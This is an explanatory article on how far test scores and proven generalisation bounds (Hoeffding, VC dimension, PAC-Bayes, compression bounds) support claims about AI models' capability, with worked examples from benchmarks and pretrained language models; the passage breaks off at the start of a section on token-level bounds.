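# Provable generalisation bounds and graded measures of AI capability

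## What a test score says about tasks outside the test

In machine learning, generalisation means a model's performance on inputs that were not in its training data. A generalisation bound is a proved limit, holding with a stated probability, on the model's error rate on such inputs. A graded measure of capability describes performance by kind of task and level of difficulty, whereas an ordinary test result is a single number. Both are meant to address the fact that a test contains only some of the tasks its users care about. For example, a hospital may know that a model answered 90% of a set of medical questions correctly, but it will ask the model different questions.

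Most such results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes how to split the data into a training set and a test set, let developers do anything they like with the training set, and rank their models on the test set.

### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

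Loss is the penalty for one answer. When answers are either right or wrong, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Risk is the average loss over the whole population of inputs. With 0-or-1 loss, the risk is the model's true error rate, and one minus the risk is its true accuracy. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because the population is too large to run through or exists only as a description, such as "questions that patients ask".

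A tester can compute only the average loss on a sample, and a great deal depends on which sample. Training adjusts a model until its loss on the training data is small, but a model that had only stored the training answers would have no loss on that data and would be guessing everywhere else. The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's risk and its average loss on its training data. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), treats this gap as the central puzzle of the theory, because modern networks have far more parameters than training examples and still do well on new data.

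A held-out test avoids the puzzle because its items were not used to train or choose the model, so stored answers don't help.

### The held-out test bound

How far can a held-out score lie from the truth? The standard answer is an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. In words: the average of many independent quantities, each confined to a fixed range, rarely lies far from its expected value, and the probability of a given miss falls exponentially with the number of quantities. Let $R$ be the model's risk, $\hat R$ its average loss on $n$ held-out items, and let every loss lie between 0 and 1. Then for any $t > 0$

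$$\Pr\left(R - \hat R \ge t\right) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The tester now picks a confidence parameter $\delta$, the probability with which the guarantee may fail, sets the right-hand side equal to it and solves for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out items right. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ is $\ln 20$, about 3.0. The allowance is the square root of $\ln(20)/2{,}000$, about 0.039. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's true accuracy is at least about 86.1%.

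The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If a tester drew many fresh sets of 1,000 items and subtracted 0.039 from each score, at least 95% of the results would lie at or below the true accuracy. Raising the confidence to 99% lowers the guaranteed accuracy only to about 85.2%. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of items, as Hardt and Recht point out in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), so halving it takes four times as many items. Hoeffding's inequality also subtracts somewhat more than necessary for scores near 0% or 100%. An exact calculation for right-or-wrong items gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 88% in the example.

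A small test can produce a bound that is true but vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than random guessing would achieve. For example, six right answers out of ten support an accuracy of at least 21%, but random guessing on questions with four options already gives 25%. Vacuous bounds are rare for held-out tests of a decent size, but they are a persistent problem for bounds that theorists derive from training data.

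### What the calculation assumes

To prove the bound, let $X_i$ be the loss on item $i$ and $R$ the risk. For any positive $s$, the average loss is at least $t$ below the risk exactly when $\exp(s\sum_i (R - X_i))$ is at least $e^{snt}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the mean of the exponential divided by $e^{snt}$. Because the items are independent, that mean is the product of the means of the factors $\exp(s(R - X_i))$. Each of these means is at most $e^{s^2/8}$, because each loss lies between 0 and 1 and has mean $R$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{ns^2/8 - snt}$, which equals $e^{-2nt^2}$ when $s = 4t$.

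The formula does not depend on the model's size, design or training method, so it applies to a linear classifier as well as to the largest language model. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) says that the validity of held-out testing depends only on independent sampling, and calls this property crucial but often overlooked. Independent sampling means that the tester draws each item separately from one fixed distribution.

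That condition is still hard to meet, partly because the test items have to be new to the model. Language models train on huge amounts of text, which can include published benchmarks, so a model may answer correctly only because it has memorised the answer. One defence is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme built on test data that model developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

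Another method is to compare a model's scores on items its developer has seen with its scores on items the developer has not. The research organisation Epoch AI can do this with FrontierMath, its benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems then in the hardest tier, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. Leakage would have raised the score on the 28 problems OpenAI had. The comparison is reassuring but imprecise, because with so few problems Epoch AI did not count the difference as statistically significant.

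The model must also not have been chosen by its score on these same items. Suppose a developer tests 100 finished models on the 1,000 items and keeps the best. The guarantee has to hold for all 100 at once, because any of them might have scored highest, so each gets only a hundredth of the 5% failure probability. The allowance grows to the square root of $\ln(2{,}000)/2{,}000$, about 0.062, and a top score of 90% supports a claim of at least 83.8% accuracy instead of 86.1%. This correction works only if the 100 models existed before anyone saw a score. Once a team changes its model in response to a holdout score, the model depends on the holdout data and the assumption behind the test no longer holds, as Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains. The practical effect is less clear. In machine-learning competitions where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one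 holdout set, a second, untouched set has shown surprisingly little overfitting.

Finally, the tasks the model is given in use must come from the same distribution as the test. Wu and colleagues state that performance under one distribution gives no principled guarantee about performance under another. Real benchmarks satisfy this condition least well, because hardly anyone builds one by drawing at random from a defined population. Experts write questions they find interesting, or editors collect existing ones, and the population those questions represent has to be imagined afterwards.

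### What the calculation leaves out

Even when every condition holds, the bound applies to average accuracy. For example, a test might contain 900 additions of two-digit numbers and 100 of ten-digit numbers. One model gets all the two-digit sums right and all the ten-digit sums wrong, while another gets 10% of each kind wrong. Both score 90%, so Hoeffding's inequality gives both the same lower bound of 86.1%. But for a user who only adds ten-digit numbers, the first model is useless, while the second is right nine times in ten.

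The score does not show which tasks a model fails, how hard those tasks are, or how the model does on eleven digits, but a claim that the model "can add" concerns all of these. The full set of tasks the claim covers is called a task family, and the test contains only part of it. Wu and colleagues use "capability" to mean a summary of how the model behaves across the whole family.

A score can also fail to show how a model reached its answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model answers the organisation's hardest problems by submitting a short computer program that returns the answer, and only the answer counts. This makes marking automatic, but it also lets a model earn the point through a numerical shortcut or a lucky assumption where a mathematician would want a proof.

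### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Some evaluators want to know only how a model does on a benchmark's questions, while others use those questions as a sample of a larger set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. The true accuracy in the Hoeffding example is a generalised accuracy.

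The share of right answers is often the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one run through the benchmark measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalised accuracy remains uncertain because the model might have scored higher or lower on a different set of questions.

Most language models vary from one attempt to the next, so both kinds of uncertainty are present. Let $n$ be the number of questions and $k$ the number of attempts at each. Write $W$ for the variance within questions, which comes from the model's inconsistency on a single question, and $B$ for the variance between questions, which comes from some questions suiting it better than others. The squared standard errors are then

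$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{W}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{generalised: } \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}.$$

Suppose a model always gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and has an even chance on each of the other 200. Its accuracy is 90%, $W$ is 0.05 and $B$ is 0.04. After one attempt per question, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 0.95 for generalised accuracy. Ten attempts per question reduce the benchmark error to 0.2 but the generalised error only to 0.67. More attempts cannot reduce the generalised error below 0.63, because they add no new questions.

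*New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer can therefore be right that its model ranks above a rival on a benchmark, yet have no good evidence that it would do so on a new set of similar questions.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and analysed the answers with generalised linear mixed models. These are regressions that estimate a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model, much as item response theory does in educational testing. The method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averaging, but it required more assumptions about the data.

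It also separated $B$ from $W$. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about small tables of data and one about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results varied more from question to question on the table puzzles, while on the logic puzzles the same model was more likely to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The average score does not show this difference. Asking again may help when a model fails a question only on some attempts, but will do little when it fails consistently.

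GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, labels each question by the level of training it calls for, from undergraduate to expert. NIST estimated how hard the questions were for language models and found only a weak relationship with these labels, with almost the same median difficulty at each level. Either people and language models find different things hard, or the labels are poor even for people. Difficulty depends on who is answering, so anyone who grades capability by difficulty has to state whom the tasks are difficult for.

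### Saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. For each of 60 language benchmarks, they divided the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get a ratio $r$. They then computed an index $e^{-r^2}$, which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation.

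The count should be treated with caution because it depends on how the index handles test size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt n$. If the top model scores 95% on a 1,000-item test and the fifth-ranked model scores 90%, their index is about 0.56, which is moderate, but it would be practically zero if the formula used all 1,000 items. When they used the full number of items instead, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, though the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. Hidden test questions made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

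The problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier, were written mostly by mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a problem from their own field. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

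The two figures come from different versions of the test. After an audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in June 2026 and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of the remaining 43 are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. The repairs can account for only a small part of the rise, since 31 of the original problems needed no correction.

At 97.6%, the model has missed one of 41 problems. A better model could solve at most one more, and a gain that small could just as easily be luck. The tier can still rank some models, since Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated for a different reason: every problem has now been solved at least once across all models and attempts.

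If a test is a sound sample of a well-defined skill, a near-perfect score reflects mastery, as Akhtar and colleagues also say, so saturation is not in itself a defect. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts and that the successful solution was close to his own.

A saturated test cannot measure how much further the ability extends. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. An answer counted only if it was a complete proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a different set of research-level problems, and neither score could have been worked out from the other.

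A test score leaves two questions open. The first is what can be guaranteed about a model's performance on tasks that nobody has tried it on. The second is how to state its capability by level, so that results on easier tasks give some information about harder ones.

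## What can be proved from training data alone

A developer who holds out test items gives up data that could have improved the model, and the held-out score does not explain why the model does well. Learning theorists have therefore tried for decades to bound a model's risk using only its training data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) describe a held-out score as a measurement after the fact. They argue that a good bound would work as a scientific theory, predicting how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and helping people design new ones.

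### Why training error needs a correction

A model's training error is the share of its training examples that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to this error, because training selects the model for its fit to those same examples.

Suppose 1,024 classifiers each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. If one does, and the learner keeps the best scorer, the classifier it keeps will have a training error of zero. Training a neural network is the same kind of search through a far larger set of candidates, so any guarantee has to allow for the size of the search.

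### A bound that covers every candidate at once

Each candidate model is a hypothesis, $h$, with risk $R(h)$ and training error $\hat R(h)$ on $m$ independently sampled examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of a single hypothesis picked in advance exceeds its training error by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2mt^2}$.

Before seeing the data, the analyst gives every hypothesis a weight $P(h)$, making sure that the weights add up to at most 1. This set of weights is called a prior. If the whole guarantee may fail with probability $\delta$, the analyst allots the share $\delta P(h)$ to hypothesis $h$. Setting $e^{-2mt^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $t$ gives each hypothesis its own allowance:

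$$t(h) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

The last step uses the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that any hypothesis at all exceeds its allowance is therefore at most the sum of the shares $\delta P(h)$, which is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

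$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

A bound that holds for all hypotheses together also holds for whichever one training selects, by whatever method. Wilson (2025) sets out this proof in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and points out that the prior does not have to be right. A prior that favours the wrong hypotheses makes the bound looser but leaves it true.

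If $N$ hypotheses all get the same weight, $\ln 1/P(h)$ is $\ln N$. The earlier correction for choosing the best of 100 finished models, which raised the allowance from 0.039 to 0.062, is this formula with $N = 100$.

Weights can also come from a code that writes each hypothesis as a string of bits, where no string is the beginning of another. If a hypothesis that takes $b$ bits gets the weight $2^{-b}$, the weights add up to at most 1, and $\ln 1/P(h)$ equals $b \ln 2$. The result is a compression bound, in which the penalty grows with the length of the model's description.

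With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the true error rate of a classifier describable in 1,000 bits is its training error rate plus the square root of $(693 + 3)/20{,}000$, which is about 0.19. If the classifier makes no errors on the training data, its true error rate is at most about 19%. For a classifier that needs 100,000 bits, the added term is about 1.86, so the bound is vacuous, since no error rate can exceed 1. With two equally common classes, the guarantee becomes worthless at about 7,200 bits (less than a kilobyte), because the term reaches 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. For a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each, the term is about 33. Large networks can get a useful bound this way only if they have far more training data or can be compressed a great deal.

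### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The classical bounds get looser as the class of hypotheses that a learner could have chosen gets larger. The best-known measure of a class's size is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its hypotheses can produce every possible labelling of those points with two labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. For example, straight lines in a plane can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but they cannot shatter any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

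For a class of VC dimension $d$, the gap between risk and training error is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d \ln m / m}$ for all hypotheses simultaneously. Such a guarantee is called uniform convergence. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), the fundamental theorem of the classical theory is that uniform convergence holds for a class under every data distribution exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. The number of parameters is an unreliable guide to VC dimension. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

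For neural networks, however, the VC dimension is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) lists networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million parameters, trained on 55,000 examples. The best known upper limits on their VC dimension range from 26 million to 187 million. Because $d$ is so much larger than $m$, the bound is vacuous by a wide margin.

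Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random noise. Toss a fair coin for each training input $x_i$ to get a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the hypothesis that agrees best with these labels, and average over the coin tosses:

$$\mathcal{R}_m(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

The corresponding bound adds this number, or in some versions twice this number, to the training error, along with a small term for confidence. If the class can match any labels, the complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Because the calculation uses the actual inputs, it can give a much tighter bound than a worst-case measure like the VC dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, mentions a related hope that large networks, when trained by the usual methods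 on natural data, might be unable in practice to fit random labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained the same networks with the same settings they had used with the true labels. The images no longer predicted the labels, so the networks could fit the training data only by memorising it.

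A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, fitted 100% of the random labels. Its accuracy on test images was 9.8%, which is chance level for ten categories. When trained on the true labels, it also fitted 100%, but its test accuracy was 86%, or 89% with weight decay and random cropping, which are commonly used to reduce overfitting. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

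A bound computed only from the network's design, the training method and the images has the same value for random labels as for the true ones. On random labels the network has a training error of 0 and a risk of 90%, so the bound must be at least 0.9 to hold. On the true labels the actual gap is only about 0.14. Such a bound is therefore nearly vacuous in both cases. The experiment shows that an informative bound has to depend on what the network learned from its data. *From Approximation to Emergence* also notes that the experiment does not show that large networks generalise badly.

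### PAC-Bayes

The union bound above already has this property, since its penalty depends on the hypothesis chosen. A more general version, which David McAllester proved in 1999, allows the learner to return a probability distribution over hypotheses. The analyst again fixes a prior $P$ in advance. After seeing the data, the learner can choose any distribution $Q$, and classifies each new input with a hypothesis drawn at random from $Q$. Let $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ be the average risk and the average training error of hypotheses drawn this way. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

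$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2(m-1)}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln\left(Q(h)/P(h)\right)$ over hypotheses drawn from $Q$. It is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on hypotheses to which $P$ assigns low probability. The learner may choose $Q$ in any way based on the data, but the bound loosens as this divergence grows.

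The compression bound is nearly a special case. If $Q$ puts all its weight on one hypothesis $h$, the divergence reduces to $\ln 1/P(h)$, which is again $b \ln 2$ with the weights $2^{-b}$. The only differences are an extra $\ln m$ and $m-1$ in place of $m$, which together raise the penalty in the 1,000-bit example from 0.187 to 0.188.

Spreading $Q$ out makes the penalty smaller. Suppose 1,024 hypotheses, each 1,000 bits long, fit the data equally well, and $Q$ picks each with equal probability. The divergence is $990 \ln 2$, because the ten bits that would single out one of them are no longer needed. The saving is much larger for a network in which millions of weights can shift a little without changing the answers.

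Dziugaite and Roy used this to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for modern neural networks. Their networks had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in the MNIST collection. They trained the networks in the ordinary way until there were almost no training errors. Then they replaced each weight with a bell curve centred on its trained value, which gave a distribution $Q$ over networks. The prior was a set of bell curves centred on the random initial weights. They then adjusted the centres and widths of the curves in $Q$ to make the bound as small as possible. Widening the curves brings $Q$ closer to the prior, but if they become too wide the network starts to make mistakes.

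Dziugaite and Roy trained six networks on true labels and obtained bounds on the error rate of between 16% and 22%. For a network trained on random labels, the formula gave 135%. The divergence was about 5,100 to 8,600 for true labels and about 201,000 for random ones, so this penalty distinguished learning from memorising, which the classical measures had failed to do.

These bounds were still loose. The networks with randomised weights got only about 3% of the test images wrong, and a held-out bound using the 10,000 test images would have been within about half a percentage point of that. The guarantee also covers only the randomised networks, not the original ones, which had slightly lower test error. The experiment established that it is possible to prove from training data alone that a network with many more parameters than examples has learned something.

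### Bounds that grow with more data

A bound should shrink as training data is added, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some well-known bounds grow. They trained five-layer networks on sets of $m$ MNIST examples, for different values of $m$. The test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, but two bounds based on the size of the network's weights rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Training on more examples moved the weights further from their starting point, which outweighed the division by $\sqrt m$ in the bounds. The problem was worst when the network updated its weights after every example, and was less severe with larger batches.

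Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some cases no uniform convergence bound can work, even one that considers only the hypotheses the algorithm produces. In their simplest example, each input has a few coordinates that reveal its class and very many that contain only noise. A linear classifier takes one training step. For a training example of class $+1$, the informative coordinates add 4 to the classifier's output and the noise, which the classifier has stored, adds about 32, so the output is about $+36$, which is correct. For a new example of the same class, the stored noise does not match the new noise and adds almost nothing, so the output is about $+4$, which is also correct. The classifier generalises almost perfectly.

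Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the outputs for class $+1$ from about $+36$ to $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets the whole altered set wrong. Yet this set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original one. Uniform convergence requires every hypothesis to have an error close to its risk on the same sample. The analyst can ignore a small fraction of unlucky samples, but these must be the same samples for every hypothesis. Since each classifier has its own bad sample, ignoring a small fraction cannot remove them all. If the test error is at most $\epsilon$, the best possible bound of this kind is at least $1-\epsilon$.

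Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network trained to separate points on two nested spheres. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples. However, the theorem covers only constructed cases and does not establish how common they are. It also does not rule out good bounds for a modified model. Deleting the stored noise from the linear classifier, for example, leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compressing or randomising a real network may have a similar effect, which would explain why Dziugaite and Roy succeeded. If this conjecture is right, the good bound explains the modified network better than the original.

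### Which measures track the gap

A bound can be too large and still be useful if it rises and falls with the true generalisation gap. To find out which measures do this, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and computed about 40 complexity measures for each. The main experiment covered all 2,187 combinations of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three values each. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss so that differences in fit would not explain the results.

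They compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if a measure puts the networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps and $-1$ if it reverses the order. VC dimension scored $-0.25$, partly because deeper networks had a higher VC dimension but smaller gaps. A measure based on the spectral norms of the layers, which limit how much each layer can stretch its input, scored $-0.54$. Measures of sharpness, which record how far the weights can move before the training error rises noticeably, did best. One of these scored 0.48, which means it ordered about three in four pairs of networks correctly. A measure taken from a PAC-Bayes bound scored 0.29.

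Averages like these can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, re-examined 24 such measures and tested how each did in its worst environment. An environment is a particular change to the training set-up. Each measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Some did well in most environments when the comparison was limited to one dataset.

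Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes in training can greatly change the measures while hardly affecting test error. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, changing the training algorithm moved one popular measure, the path norm, from about 100,000 to about 0.1. The PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for three datasets of clearly different difficulty. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data, did follow the difficulty of the data. But it does not depend on how the network was trained, so it cannot show what a better training method achieves.

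A proven upper bound on the generalisation gap may not rise and fall with the gap itself. If the bound is a thousand times larger than the gap, either can change substantially without the other. When comparing two real networks, how well a measure has tracked the gap in experiments therefore matters more than whether it comes from a theorem.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues proved that when the class of hypotheses is large compared with the data, no bound computed only from the training set and the chosen hypothesis can always be close to the true risk. For example, suppose a class can shatter $d$ equally likely inputs, and the training set covers half of them. In one situation, the learner returns a hypothesis that is exactly right, so its risk is 0. In another, the learner picks at random among all the hypotheses that fit the training data. The chosen hypothesis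 then gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, so its risk is about 1/4. The training set and the chosen hypothesis can be identical in both situations, so any estimate computed from them alone must be wrong by about 1/8 or more in one of the two.

Knowing the training algorithm helps only up to a point. With so little data, an algorithm that learns some tasks well must fail on others, and the training data may look alike in both cases. The paper's example is parity, where the right answer depends on whether a certain subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. For a natural group of algorithms that learn some parity tasks, every estimate of the risk has at least a 14% chance of being off by 0.25 or more on some tasks.

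The theorem concerns bounds meant to be tight for all data and all algorithms, and Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that such generality may not be needed. A bound can be tight for the network being studied and loose elsewhere, and anyone who computes it can see whether the result is useful. They recommend that theorists state for which data or algorithms they expect a bound to be tight. The theorem doesn't affect held-out tests, because fresh labels distinguish the lucky learner from the unlucky one.

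### Whether simplicity explains the puzzle

Wilson argues that the random-label result is less mysterious than it seemed, because generalisation depends on which solutions a learner prefers, and a very flexible learner can strongly prefer simple ones. He gives the example of a polynomial of degree 150, fitted with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of $x$. The fit is a straight line when the data lie on one, but bends through every point when the data are pure noise. Like Zhang and colleagues' networks, the polynomial can fit noise, yet it still generalises when the data have a simple pattern. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard limit on what the model can represent.

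The compression bound expresses this idea in numbers. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten categories contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them all can hardly have a shorter description. The bound's penalty is then about 1.07, however many images there are. True labels follow patterns, so a network may fit them with a much shorter description. Wilson cites a 2022 bound that guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

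Zhang and colleagues suggested that training prefers simple solutions because of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which in linear models picks the solution with the smallest weights. Wilson thinks the main reason is instead that solutions that generalise take up much more of the space of possible weights. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss, and these networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

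Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this type. Classical theory proves that a small class of hypotheses generalises, but they know of no theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to its performance. The length of a description depends on the code, so changing the code can make a short description long. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of good method.

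The proof of the compression bound never uses simplicity. It works because few hypotheses can have short descriptions in any one code, so it would work equally well for a code that gave its shortest strings to bizarre hypotheses. Wilson replies to the worry about the choice of code by arguing that translating between two programming languages takes only some kilobytes. That is negligible beside terabytes of training data, but with 10,000 examples, one extra kilobyte would on its own give a penalty of more than 0.5. The bound proves that a particular network generalises if it fits its data and has a short enough description in a code chosen beforehand. It does not explain why networks with short descriptions can fit real data, and that part of the explanation rests on experiments.

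### What the theorems take for granted

A bound computed from training data is a proven upper limit on one model's average error on new inputs from the same source. It requires no held-out items and holds regardless of how the model was found. A small bound proves that the model generalises, but a vacuous one doesn't show whether it does, since many networks with vacuous bounds do very well on held-out tests.

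The analyst must fix the prior or code without looking at the training data. They may try several if the bound accounts for the number tried, which usually loosens it only slightly. Choosing the best of 1,000 priors adds $\ln 1{,}000$, about 7, to a numerator that was 696 in the 1,000-bit example. Dziugaite and Roy accounted for their choice of the prior's width in this way. But an analyst who designs the code around the finished model can make the model's description as short as they like, so the resulting bound is meaningless.

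Like the held-out bound, these theorems assume that examples are sampled independently from one unchanging distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. If every picture appears ten times in a training set of 10,000, only 1,000 examples are independent, and the penalty for a 1,000-bit classifier rises from 0.19 to 0.59. Each word in a text depends heavily on the words before it, so anyone applying these theorems to a language model must first decide what counts as one example.

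## Bounds computed for pretrained language models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. During pretraining, its developers adjust it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, so any bound above that is vacuous.

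The compression bound does not apply directly to this loss. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, the loss has no upper limit, and describing a large model takes billions of bits.

### Documents as examples

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first useful generalisation bounds for pretrained language models. They treated each document as one example and used its average loss per token as the loss. Documents can be independent draws from one source even though the words within each document depend on each other.

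To limit the loss, they used prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a small share of uniform guessing. If the model gives a token the probability $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the smoothed probability is

$$p_s = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

The smoothed probability never falls below $\alpha/V$, so the loss stays within a range of width $\Delta = \log_2\left(1 + (1-\alpha)V/\alpha\right)$. With GPT-2's vocabulary and $\alpha = 0.1$, the range is 18.8 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces accuracy less but widens the range. The compression bound then holds with its penalty multiplied by $\Delta$ and with $m$ equal to the number of documents.

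Model size remains a problem. A model with 7 billion weights stored at 4 bits each takes 28 billion bits, so $\ln 1/P(h)$ is about 19.4 billion. With ten million documents, the square root in the penalty is about 31. Multiplying this by the range gives a penalty of nearly 600 bits per token, while random guessing gives a loss of about 15 bits per token.

Lotfi and colleagues therefore trained models that they could describe very briefly, using a method they call SubLoRA. Training starts from random weights that a short seed can reproduce, so only the changes need describing. An existing technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change in each large weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries. SubLoRA generates all of those entries by multiplying one short list of numbers by a fixed random matrix. After training, the researchers round the numbers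 in the list and store them in a compact code.

For the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million weights, the bound was 12.12 bits per token with SubLoRA and 70.76 with ordinary training. The SubLoRA model had the useful guarantee but performed poorly. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary model, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences.

The paper also concludes that larger models compress better and have better bounds, but the evidence for this is thin. Across five sizes from 124 million to 849 million weights, the bounds lay between 11.95 and 12.12 bits and followed no steady trend. There is better evidence that the bounds depend on structure the model has found in the order of words. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on the model's single best guess became vacuous.

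### Tokens as examples

A collection of text has many more tokens than documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count each token as an example, even though tokens are not independent.

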